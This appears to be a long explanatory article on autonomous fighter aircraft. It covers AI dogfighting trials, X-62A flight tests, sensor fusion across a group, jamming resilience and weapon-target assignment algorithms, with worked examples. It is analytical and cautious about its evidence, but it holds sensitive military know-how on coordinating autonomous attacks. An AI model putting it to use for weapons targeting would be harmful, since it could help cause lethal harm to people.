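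The software also used tactics that pilots learn to avoid. Air Force training rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and limit the angles from which a pilot may fire the gun, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Heron's program did not have to follow these rules, though it stayed within the turning limits of a real F-16. It flew straight at its opponent and kept shooting at very close range. Banger began by following the rules, then experimented, and lasted longer in every round but never scored a hit. This suggests that the rules explain only part of Banger's defeat, although five fights are too few to say how much.

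The scoring also favoured such attacks. In the final between the two programs, Lockheed's scored 7% more hits, but from farther away, where they did less damage. Heron's usually won the first head-on exchange with little health left. A real fighter that had taken so much gunfire might not get home. The trials showed that a policy could learn to fly and shoot better than an expert under those rules and with perfect information, but they did not test whether it could find an opponent.

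### Preparing a policy for a real aircraft

A policy needs more practice than real flights can supply, because flights are expensive and their data is scarce and often secret. Dantas and colleagues note that training carries over to real flight better when the simulator reproduces the aircraft, its sensors and its weapons faithfully. Small differences between computers can also matter. When Pope and colleagues ran the same network on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about 0.000001, probably because of rounding. Repeated 50 times a second, the error sometimes turned a win into a loss. They solved the problem by cutting observations to six decimal places and actions to two.

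A policy can also receive inputs outside the range it was trained on. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor whose policy received the time since the start of the engagement. This value stayed low in simulation, but in flight tests the software ran continuously while a human operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off. The value rose far above anything in training, and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input, which had never helped the policy make decisions.

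Developers cannot measure every property of an aircraft exactly, so they often vary those properties in simulation, a technique called *domain randomisation*. For a policy that races small drones, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports varying thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10% in either direction and mass by up to 5%, and adding delays of up to 40 milliseconds. To cope with such changes, a policy must respond to what the aircraft is doing instead of repeating a memorised sequence of commands. Too much variation may make the policy cautious, because it has to handle properties that no real aircraft will have. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which indiscriminate randomisation made performance worse. They measured how each of their quadrotors responded on about 50 manual flights before choosing what to vary.

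They then flew one pursuer and one evader, trained by simple self-play, in a room 6 metres wide. Neither drone crashed in ten flights, and the pursuer kept the evader in view 64% of the time, the same as in matching simulations. However, results varied almost three times as much between real flights as between simulated ones, and the evader's top speeds were about 16% lower in the real flights, which also lasted much longer. Cameras around the room tracked both drones, so the experiment tested how well the flying transferred from simulation, but not how well a drone could see its opponent with onboard sensors.

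### The first flights on a fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified to imitate other aircraft. Software can fly it while a safety pilot on board is ready to take over. DARPA had planned to try its dogfighting software on smaller aircraft first, but went straight to the X-62A and saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, programs from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory tested its own software for fights beyond visual range in the same campaign. The U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports a total of 12 flights.

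The aircraft was actually flying, but the opponents and weapons existed only in software. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported some differences from the simulations but no major issues. Engineers changed the programs between flights, altering more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights by September 2023.

That month the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these dogfights the first tests of AI against a human pilot in the air. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance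 between them in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights, and officials reported no violations of the training rules.

The X-62A's software had to fight differently from the 2020 winner, which Heron Systems built. Shield AI bought Heron in 2021, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Shield AI's engineers worked with a minimum separation of 1,000 feet and a minimum height of 10,000 feet, which ruled out Heron's point-blank attacks. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one of the engineers recalls that on early test flights the program still closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance. The engineers added it to the training, and the company says later flights were safer and more precise. Before any flight, the program was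 supposed to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it started from an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive.

Nobody has published the score of the real dogfights, which officials withheld for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Hefron argued that asking who won missed much of the tests' purpose. He wanted to establish that such software could be tested safely in the air, and he said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that gaps between simulated and real tests remained. Shield AI's president has said that its fighter software wins 99.9% of engagements, but that figure means little without details of the opponents and conditions. The flights are good evidence that a learned policy can manoeuvre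 hard near a crewed aircraft and obey safety rules, but no evidence that it beats human pilots outside a simulator.

The software also still had an advantage that no pilot in combat has. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the X-62A's software received its data about the opponent directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, rather than from sensors. A real sensor can produce megabits of data every second, and someone has to decide how to convert it into inputs a policy can use. Warning receivers also report threats that aren't there, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that contrasts too little with the sky. The Air Force's VENOM F-16s are meant to give the software data from operational sensors instead.

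### A simulated missile and a real sensor

The Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin next used the X-62A to test missile evasion, in a project called *Have Remy*. They flew the tests in autumn 2025 and announced the project in February 2026. Lockheed trained dozens of policies in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, then moved the best on to more realistic simulations. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that the team hoped the real aircraft would fall within the range of conditions covered in training. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the training included billions of simulated missions.

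The aircraft flew at least five policies over about half a dozen flights and more than 100 tests. The crew took off, chose a policy and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control until the aircraft had dodged the simulated missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Mostly it did what pilots expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Once, to go left, it banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and then it dived. An unfamiliar manoeuvre may be a good one that pilots dislike because it is uncomfortable, or it may exploit something that is true only of the simulated missile. The flights could not show which, because they used no real missile.

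The participants agreed that the training had carried over to the real aircraft, but they published no rate of successful escapes. They had not set out to dodge every missile, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. Lockheed also reproduced the in-flight behaviour in its simulator, so that engineers could find and fix faults within hours. The tests are useful evidence about the flying but not about missile detection, because the policy started from a simulated warning. Defense One (2026) describes the threat as a ground-launched missile, so the project did not reproduce an exchange between two fighters either.

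The opponent's position first came from a real sensor in April 2026, in a project called *Have Heat*. The X-62A carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat, and a policy used the pod's data to steer towards a live T-38 jet trainer. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the policy did this in real time. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the policy flew 27 intercepts in eight flights.

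The company doesn't say how many attempts were made or how hard the T-38 tried to get away. Reaching an intercept position is also only the start of a fight. In 2023 the software faced a human who fought back, but it didn't have to find him. The published accounts of the 2026 tests, in which it had to use a real sensor, don't describe a dogfight. The Test Pilot School plans to add a radar next, which would give the policy another source of data but also require it to handle cases where data from the two sensors conflict.

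## How a group builds a shared picture, and what happens when its links fail

The aircraft in a group observe the sky from different places, at slightly different moments, and only radio connects them, whereas a radar and an infrared sensor on one aircraft share a position and are connected by cable. The group's software has to turn the detections into a single list of the other aircraft in the sky, with a position and velocity for each. Each entry on the list is a *track*, and combining the data is called *sensor fusion*. With a good shared list, blue can act on a red aircraft that only its wingman can detect. If the links fail, blue's list may be old or wrong.

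### From separate detections to a common track

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Suppose blue already has a track on red. The software predicts where red should be now, often by assuming it has flown straight at constant speed, and increases the expected error in case it has turned. Then a sensor measures, for example, red's distance and bearing.

Next the software matches the measurement to a track. It compares each detection with the prediction and ignores those too far away, given the expected errors. For two measured quantities, a limit of about three times the expected error keeps 99% of the true detections. If several candidates remain, the quickest method picks the pairings with the smallest total distance, but it can swap the tracks of two red aircraft whose paths cross. Slower methods average over the plausible pairings, or keep several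 until later measurements show which is correct.

The software then averages the matched measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Engineers express precision as *variance*, the square of the typical error. Two independent measurements with variances a and b have a combined variance of ab/(a + b), which is always smaller than either. Finally, the aircraft passes on the result, with its uncertainty and the time of the measurement.

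Two aircraft can also find out something that neither could alone. An infrared sensor measures direction but not distance, so one bearing only places red somewhere along a line. A bearing from a second aircraft crosses that line and gives a position. Suppose the two aircraft are 20 kilometres apart, red is 80 kilometres ahead, and each bearing has a typical error of 1 degree. The lines cross at only about 14 degrees, so a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way towards or away from the pair. For a distance R, a separation B and a bearing error δ in radians, the range error is roughly:

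√2 · δ · R²/B = 1.41 × 0.0175 × 80²/20 ≈ 8 kilometres

The sideways error is only about 1 kilometre. Doubling the separation halves the range error, but doubling the distance to red quadruples it. Repeated measurements reduce random errors, but they don't reduce a fixed error, such as one caused by a slightly misaligned sensor, unless the software also estimates it.

A group needs to keep a second viewpoint on a target even after locating it. *Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (Draves, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) simulated satellites that track aircraft by direction alone. The software started a track only when two satellites had detected something, and it soon located every target. Near the end, the error on one target grew again because its track had lost the second viewpoint. The software caused this by discarding any satellite's data that was hard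 to match, and it used less than 80% of the satellites' tracks. This helped avoid wrong matches but left some targets with few viewpoints.

### When one report counts twice

Suppose two aircraft each send blue a report of red's position, with a typical error of 2 kilometres and therefore a variance of 4. The formula gives a combined variance of 2, or an error of about 1.4 kilometres. But if the second aircraft only relayed the first one's report, its message adds no information, and the true variance is still 4. With four copies of the report, the calculated variance falls to 1 while the real error stays the same.

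This *double counting* makes the calculated error too small. The software uses that error to decide which new detections could belong to red, so it may reject correct ones and start a second track for the same aircraft. Blue then has two opponents on its list instead of one. Blue's estimate of whether a missile can reach red will also look more certain than it should.

Relaying is only one cause. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) also lists shared starting estimates, overlapping observations and common assumptions about how targets move. *CONSORT* (2026), on robots that navigate without GPS, describes the same problem when teammates exchange estimates of their own positions. Both use a cautious rule called *covariance intersection*, which combines two variances P₁ and P₂ as follows:

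1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1

If both variances are 4, the combined variance is 4 whatever the value of ω. The rule is safe even if blue can't tell how much the reports overlap, but it also gives 4 when the reports are fully independent and the correct variance is 2.

Covariance intersection sacrifices less precision when the aircraft have different viewpoints. In an example with invented numbers, one aircraft knows red's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 64, and the other aircraft has the reverse. With ω at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 2 in both directions. Treating the reports as independent would give about 1, but both results are far below the 64 that each aircraft has in its worse direction.

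A group can avoid much of this caution by recording where its information came from. In the satellite simulation, two computers received overlapping data and sent each other the ID numbers of the sensor tracks they had used. Simple rules then determined which computer should drop the duplicates. The two produced the same track histories as a single central computer, though the delay between them was only 10 milliseconds. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) describes a related simulation of a larger system, in which decentralised fusion created more duplicate tracks and took longer to remove them. When the satellites also chose where to point their own sensors, a score for how completely they tracked the targets fell from 0.347 to 0.192.

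### What the links have to carry

Sharing raw sensor data would give the most accurate common picture, but it needs the most bandwidth. A track is far smaller, with six numbers for position and velocity and another 21 for their errors and how those errors depend on one another. At 32 bits per number, that is 864 bits, so an aircraft that sends 20 tracks ten times a second needs about 173,000 bits per second, plus labels and times. Messages in the maritime study contain only position and its errors, which cuts their size to a third.

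The drawback of this saving is that if blue's wingman matched the wrong detections, blue receives a neat but false track and has no raw data to correct it with.

Aircraft can also send fewer messages. *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, a 1997 paper, compared simulated teams that sent messages selectively, weighing the value of each, with more cautious teams that communicated as a matter of course. The selective teams did well in their exercises, while the cautious ones sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages.

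Even a correct track becomes misleading when it arrives late. Suppose red flies at 300 metres per second and begins a turn at five times gravity just after the wingman's last measurement. If blue assumes a straight path, its estimate is about 100 metres out after 2 seconds and 2.3 kilometres out after 10. Late messages can also arrive in the wrong order. The textbook's remedy is to keep a short history of estimates, insert the late measurement at the time the sensor took it, and recalculate everything since. This works only if the message gives the time of measurement and not just the time of sending. Blue still has to guess what red has done since the measurement.

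An opponent can also detect any transmission. Two hostile receivers can locate blue by crossing their bearings on its radio, just as blue and its wingman located red. Infrared sensors let the pair search without using radar, but this helps less if the pair must transmit constantly to compare bearings. Lower power and narrow radio beams make detection harder, but they also make it harder to reach teammates who are far away or in an unexpected place.

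### Jamming, and learned ways round it

An opponent can also transmit noise to drown out the group's messages. The highest data rate C that a link can carry depends on its bandwidth B and on S, the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise and interference:

C = B · log₂(1 + S)

A 20-megahertz link can carry at most 80 million bits per second if the signal is 15 times as strong as the interference, 20 million if they are equally strong, and 2.8 million if the signal is a tenth as strong. Real radios carry less, and many stop working below some ratio of signal to interference. A link too poor for raw sensor data may still be good enough for tracks.

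The group can improve S by moving, changing channel or using better antennas. Lourenço and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, simulated four drones whose antennas pick up very little from one chosen direction, the *null*. With the drones in fixed positions, an optimiser found better settings than pointing every null straight at the jammer. Once the drones could move, pointing the nulls at the jammer and optimising only the positions worked as well or better, and took much less computing. The reported improvements reach 210,000%, which probably reflects the set-up more than the method, because the jammer's listed power comes to 10 megawatts, against a tenth of a watt for each drone.

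In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether a group could learn to share its channels under jamming. They simulated ten transmitter-receiver pairs with ten, eight or four channels. One jammer listened to one channel at a time. Depending on how much power it picked up, it stayed there or moved to the next channel, with fixed probabilities. Each pair chose a channel and a power level based on the power it sensed on every channel, its last choice and the resulting data rate. During training, a central neural network used the state of the whole system to score the pairs' joint choices. After training, each pair chose independently.

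The researchers first compared the learned policies with an ideal controller that always knew where the jammer was, in a test where only one pair could use a channel at a time. The policies came close to the ideal when channels were plentiful but fell further behind when there were only four. Even with the ideal controller, a combat group of ten pairs sharing four channels would have six pairs silent. Three would transmit at full power, and one would use the jammed channel too quietly to trigger the jammer.

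In a second test, distant pairs could share a channel and signal strength varied at random. The learned policies were now compared with two simple rules. One favoured channels that had worked well or that it had seldom tried, and the other kept its channel until reception got worse, then switched to the quietest one. With ten pairs on four channels, the learned policies achieved a data rate more than 50% higher than the rules did. The policies maintained their performance after training stopped, when each pair had only its own observations.

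This is decent evidence that radios can learn to avoid interfering with each other without exchanging messages to coordinate. The evidence is weaker for combat because there was only one jammer, it did not learn, and an average data rate does not show whether the track that blue needed got through.

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Attacks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gain of about 50% over simple rules. In this study, five relay drones served moving ground vehicles near two fixed jammers. The drones first learned to keep away from the jammers, but this took them too far from the vehicles, so later in training they moved closer again. All the results come from one training run in an area 120 metres wide.

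*A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on mixed swarms, whose members differ in hardware, role or the environment they work in. It cites a 40% higher success rate under jamming for learned policies than for traditional protocols. That figure comes from a single 2023 study, which Abolhassani and colleagues describe as dealing with static jammers. According to the review, the field also has no standard measures of performance, so the 40% figure and the two 50% figures can't be compared. All three come from simulated jamming without aircraft in flight.

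### Central node, mesh or no messages

The damage from a lost link depends on how the group is connected. In a centralised group, every aircraft sends its data to one *central node*, which works out the common picture and sends it back. This makes the best use of the evidence because the node receives every measurement and can count each one only once, but it also makes the whole group depend on one aircraft.

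In a *mesh*, aircraft exchange information with their neighbours, and a message can take another route if one link fails. DARPA wants the tactical software from its AIR programme to run in this distributed way and in real time. In one method from the textbook, each aircraft repeatedly averages its new evidence with that of its neighbours until all have the same average, then multiplies that average by the number of aircraft to get the total.

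The last step goes wrong if a group of six splits into two groups of three and the software still multiplies by six, because each half then counts its own evidence twice. A mesh therefore needs to track which drones are still connected, and this is hardest when links are failing.

A group can also work without messages. Each aircraft then acts on what its own sensors detect, including its teammates' movements, and on shared rules or training.

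| Structure | If one link drops | If one aircraft is lost | If all links fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central node | One aircraft loses the common picture, and the group loses its data | Little changes, unless it was the node, in which case everyone loses the common picture | Each aircraft has only its own tracks and an ageing copy of the common picture |
| Mesh | Messages take another route if there is one | The group may split if that aircraft was the only connection between two parts | The same as for a central node |
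| No messages | Nothing changes | The group loses one aircraft's sensors and weapons | Nothing changes |

The bottom row looks best only because a group that exchanges no messages has few abilities to lose when links fail. It cannot cross bearings or warn a teammate about a red aircraft behind it. Joshi and colleagues call such groups immune to jamming but less efficient at coordinating. They cite search drones that found 77% of the victims in simulated disaster zones without exchanging messages, but those drones faced no enemy trying to shoot them down.

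For groups that do communicate, the review recommends placing relays on high-flying, long-endurance aircraft, and argues that this hierarchy is more robust than a flat network. It also warns that losing a relay can split the group. The hierarchy can still be more robust if there is a spare relay, but the spare takes another aircraft away from the fight.

Most real groups would probably have intermittent links. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports trials with four robots that recalculated a short plan at every step. The robots reliably reached their goals without colliding even when communication was off for 75% of a run, but their performance broke down at 95%. Intermittent links are easier to handle in collision avoidance than in combat, however, because a robot can cope with an old message if its teammates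 move predictably.

A policy trained with lost messages can do worse when every message arrives. In *UC-PSRO* (2026), a paper on simulated hostile swarms, one such policy succeeded in 35% of its missions when every message arrived and 62% when three-quarters of them were lost. The policy may have learned to do without messages and done worse when it had to deal with them, and jamming is unlikely to be good for a swarm. A rule-based controller that was given the objective's location succeeded almost every time, so the task may not have needed much communication. Long, irregular gaps are still a weak point in this research, since most methods for coping with late messages deal with delay and outdated information, according to *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026).

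### When the group splits

Suppose jamming cuts a group of six into two groups of three, and both have a track on red. Red then turns. One half detects the turn, but the other no longer detects red and extends its old track in a straight line. Within ten seconds, their estimates of red's position can differ by more than 2 kilometres. The halves also can't tell each other whether they have fired or exchange the messages needed to divide targets well, so both may attack the same target or each may leave it to the other.

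More messages cannot fully solve this. Computer scientists call it the *coordinated attack problem*, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. Two generals will win only if they attack together, but they communicate by messengers who may be captured. One sends a time for the attack but can't be sure it arrived. The other confirms, but can't be sure the confirmation arrived.

No number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange of messages did. Its last message may be lost, and the sender, who can't know whether it arrived, attacks either way. The receiver must then attack either way too, so the exchange would work without that message. The same argument removes every other message in turn, until the generals attack without having communicated, which they had ruled out. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) calls this the first problem in distributed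 computing to be proved unsolvable.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, explain the result through *common knowledge*, which means that both generals know the plan, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. A joint attack requires common knowledge, and messages that might not arrive can't create it. The proof rules out certainty, but the generals can still have good odds of coordinating. If each copy of a message has a one in ten chance of being lost, independently of the others, three copies will all be lost only once in a thousand times. But a jammer that stops the first copy will probably stop the other two.

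*A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the proof also assumes the generals start with no plan to attack. Unreliable messages cannot add common knowledge, according to *Common knowledge revisited*, but the parties still have whatever common knowledge they started with when the messages stop. A group can therefore agree before take-off what each aircraft will do if the links fail, such as which part of the sky it will cover, how high it will fly and when it will leave. Flying at separate heights prevents collisions even if the two halves of the group disagree about everything else.

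If the rule is to switch to the plan after, say, ten seconds without a message, one aircraft may switch while its teammate carries on as before, because a link can fail in one direction first. Switching at a fixed clock time avoids this, but the aircraft may then switch while the links are working well. Without any such arrangement, teammates are slow to agree. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) reports that simulated football players took significantly longer to settle on the same team plan when they could not communicate.

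A plan agreed beforehand relies on the planners' guess about the fight. If the opponent turns up somewhere unexpected, the whole group may carry out the wrong plan, and an opponent who works out the plan can exploit it. The safest plans therefore do little more than keep the aircraft apart, limit what each may attack and bring them back to where their links are likely to work.

When the links return, the two halves have to merge their pictures. They may have given red different track numbers, so joining the lists would show two red aircraft. The two tracks also share all the measurements from before the split, and the software would count these twice if it treated the tracks as independent. To avoid this, it needs either a record of which measurements went into each track or a cautious rule such as covariance intersection. The merge also comes just when every aircraft has a backlog to send.

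## How targets are divided among the aircraft

Once a group shares a list of tracks, it has to decide which aircraft attacks which target. In a simple example from Brunet's (2008) MIT thesis, *Consensus-Based Auctions for Decentralized Task Assignment*, two drones each pick the closest of two tasks without considering the other drone. Both pick the same task, so the other goes undone and one drone's trip is wasted. In air combat, however, sending two weapons at one target can be sensible, because the first may miss. The group therefore has to decide how many weapons to send at each target, as well as which aircraft should fire them.

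### The formula and a worked example

Operations researchers call this the *weapon-target assignment problem*. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, trace it to a 1958 paper by Manne, who looked for the plan that leaves the least expected target value:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the kill probability of weapon i against it. The planner chooses xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. Each weapon can go to only one target, but several can go to the same one. The product Π multiplies the chances that each of those weapons fails, which gives the target's chance of surviving them all. The sum Σ adds the surviving value over all targets.

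Suppose three blue aircraft with one missile each face two red aircraft, A and B. A is worth 10, perhaps because it is about to fire, and B is worth 6.

| Weapon | Kill probability on A | Kill probability on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If each aircraft considers only its own shot, all three attack A. The expected value destroyed by weapon 1 is 10 × 0.8 = 8 against A and 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 against B. For weapon 2 it is 6 against A and 3 against B, and for weapon 3 it is 5 and 3. With all three attacking A, it survives with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04. The expected surviving value is therefore 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 for A plus 6 for B, a total of 6.4.

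A *greedy* planner assigns one weapon at a time. At each step it picks the weapon and target that would most reduce the expected surviving value, given the weapons already assigned. This reduction is called the *marginal return*.

| Step | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 | Weapon 3 | Choice | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 8, B 5.4 | A 6, B 3 | A 5, B 3 | Weapon 1 to A | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| 2 | assigned | A 1.2, B 3 | A 1, B 3 | Weapon 2 to B | 2 + 3 = 5 |
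| 3 | assigned | assigned | A 1, B 1.5 | Weapon 3 to B | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |

Weapons 2 and 3 tie at the second step, but the total is 3.5 whichever goes first.

There are only eight ways to use all three weapons, so it is easy to check them all. The best plan sends weapon 1 to B, leaving 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the other two to A, leaving 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, for a total of 2.6. The greedy planner missed this plan because it assigned weapon 1 to A first, and weapon 1 was the only one with a good chance against B. Moving one weapon at a time would not have fixed the mistake, because any single change to the greedy plan leaves more value, and the best plan differs from it in all three assignments.

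### Why the problem is hard, and how much that matters

Each extra weapon multiplies the number of possible plans by the number of targets. Six aircraft with two missiles each, facing six targets, have 6¹² (about 2.2 billion) possible plans, even if they must fire every missile.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is *NP-complete*, according to Mammadov and colleagues. A proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody has found a fast method that solves every case. Such a method would also solve a large family of other hard problems quickly. Strictly, the term applies only to the yes-or-no question of whether any plan leaves less than a given value.

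The problem is hard even when there are only two targets, both are worth the same, and each weapon works equally well against either. The product of the targets' chances of survival is then the same however blue divides the weapons. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so blue would ideally give both targets the same chance of surviving. To check whether this is possible, blue must determine whether the chances of surviving each weapon can be split into two groups with equal products, which is an NP-complete problem. The difficulty arises because the effects of weapons sent against the same target interact. If each target could receive only one weapon, the Hungarian algorithm would quickly find the best plan.

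However, NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with their size, and a dozen missiles is a small case. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that with the original formula, 200 weapons and 200 targets take at least several tens of minutes. Bertsimas and Paskov's 2025 method took about a tenth of a second on an ordinary desktop computer, and 5 milliseconds with 20 weapons and 10 targets. It treats every set of weapons that could attack one target as a *pattern*. There are too many patterns to list, so the program starts with a few, finds the best combination of those, and adds a new pattern only if it could improve the result.

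The largest problems can still take a long time to solve. With 5,000 targets, the method took 22 seconds for 5,000 weapons and more than 19 minutes for 7,500. But a combat group with a few dozen missiles could probably find the best plan many times a second. Getting the data to one computer is harder, because a central planner needs every kill probability, and these change whenever an aircraft turns. The group also loses its plan if it loses the planner.

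*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which tests a language model as the planner, describes the usual alternative, an *auction* in which each aircraft calculates its own bids and exchanges them with its neighbours. An auction works better when communication is limited but gives weaker guarantees about the quality of the plan.

### Auctions without an auctioneer

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the standard methods. In the *consensus-based auction algorithm* (CBAA), each aircraft keeps a list of the highest bid it has received for each target. A bid is an aircraft's estimate of what it would gain by attacking the target. An aircraft without a target finds those where it can beat the highest bid on its list, then bids on the one with the largest estimated gain.

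The aircraft then send their lists to their neighbours, and each keeps the highest bid for every target. An aircraft that finds a higher bid on its target gives the target up and bids on another in the next round. Agreement takes longer when a message needs more relays to cross the group.

In the worked example, the three aircraft first bid 8, 6 and 5 for target A, and aircraft 1 wins. The other two then bid 3 each for target B, so a fixed rule has to break the tie, for example by favouring the lower aircraft number. If aircraft 2 wins, aircraft 3 stays idle, because CBAA allows only one aircraft per target. The surviving value is 2 + 3 = 5.

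Brunet's thesis stresses that these aircraft can agree on the assignment without first agreeing on the situation. Two aircraft can disagree by a kilometre about red's position and still agree on which aircraft will attack it. But they must use the same track number for the same aircraft. If a fusion error has put red on the list twice, an auction will assign it twice.

The *consensus-based bundle algorithm* (CBBA) lets each aircraft take several targets, but assigns each target to only one aircraft. An aircraft builds an ordered list of targets, say A and then B, and its bid for each is the value that target would add to those before it on the list. Its messages contain the highest bids, who made them, and when it last received information about each teammate, so that old information doesn't overwrite new. If the aircraft loses A to a higher bidder, it also gives up B and any later targets,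 because it calculated those bids assuming it would attack A first.

Brunet shows that both methods always achieve at least half the best possible score. For CBAA, this is because each winning bid can block at most two choices in the best plan, one that needed the same aircraft and one that needed the same target. Neither was worth more than the winning bid, or it would have won instead, so the best plan is worth at most twice the auction's score. In a bad case, one aircraft might gain 10 from target A or 9 from target B, while another gains 9 from A and cannot reach B. The auction gives A to the first aircraft and scores 10, but the best plan scores 18. Typical cases are much better, and in Brunet's simulations CBAA scored less than 6% below the best possible.

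*A Multi-Target Consensus-Based Auction Algorithm for Distributed Target Assignment*, from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, adapts the approach to combat beyond visual range. Mammadov and colleagues say it guarantees at least 50% of the best result.

A guarantee of at least half the best score is weak for a commander. In the worked example, the best plan destroys 13.4 of the 16 points of value, so half is only 6.7. Even the uncoordinated plan, which sends all three weapons at A, meets the guarantee by destroying 9.6. The guarantee for the Xi'an method also applies to the method's own score, which is calculated from the geometry between the aircraft, not from each target's chance of survival. A geometric score may suit long-range combat, where position matters so much, but half the best score doesn't necessarily mean half as many aircraft shot down.

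### Distributed Marginal Return

In November 2026, Mammadov and colleagues at Adelaide University and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group published *Distributed Marginal Return* (DMR), an auction method that can assign several weapons to one target. The aircraft share a list of targets and their values, but each knows only its own weapons at first. The basic formula gives no reason to keep a missile for later, but DMR adds the cost of every weapon used to the surviving value, so holding fire can be the better choice. If each missile in the worked example cost 2.5 points, the best plan would keep weapon 3, because firing it at A would reduce the surviving value by only 2.

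Every aircraft starts a round with the same current plan. It considers moving each of its weapons to every other target, or withdrawing the weapon, and makes a bid for every change that would improve the plan. A bid lists the weapon, its proposed target, its previous target, the kill probability, the cost and the marginal return. The aircraft send their bids to one another, and each sorts the combined list from the highest return to the lowest. It accepts the top bid, deletes every bid that conflicts with it, and repeats this with the remaining bids until none are left. All the aircraft apply the same rules to the same list, so they reach the same plan without a vote, provided they break ties the same way.

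Two bids conflict if they use the same weapon or if any target, new or previous, appears in both. The second condition is necessary because the value of a shot depends on which other weapons are attacking the same target. Weapon 2 would gain 6 if it were the only weapon attacking A, but only 1.2 if weapon 1 were already attacking it.

Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from non-conflicting bids add up exactly. The total to be minimised has one term per target, and each term depends only on the weapons sent to that target. Moving one weapon changes at most two terms, those for its old and new targets. Two moves with no target in common change different terms, so neither affects the gain from the other. The group can therefore accept many non-conflicting bids in one round without recalculating their gains.

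In the worked example, with no cost for firing, the first round contains six bids. The highest bid, 8, assigns weapon 1 to target A and removes weapon 1's other bid and all other bids on A. Weapons 2 and 3 still have bids of 3 for target B. Weapon 2 wins the tie, which removes weapon 3's bid. The expected surviving value falls by 8 + 3 = 11, from 16 to 5. In the second round, weapon 3 bids 1.5 for B and 1 for A, and is assigned to B. No weapon has a helpful bid in the third round, so DMR stops with an expected surviving value of 3.5, the same result as the greedy planner. DMR stops when no change to a single weapon helps, and reaching the best plan here takes three changes at once.

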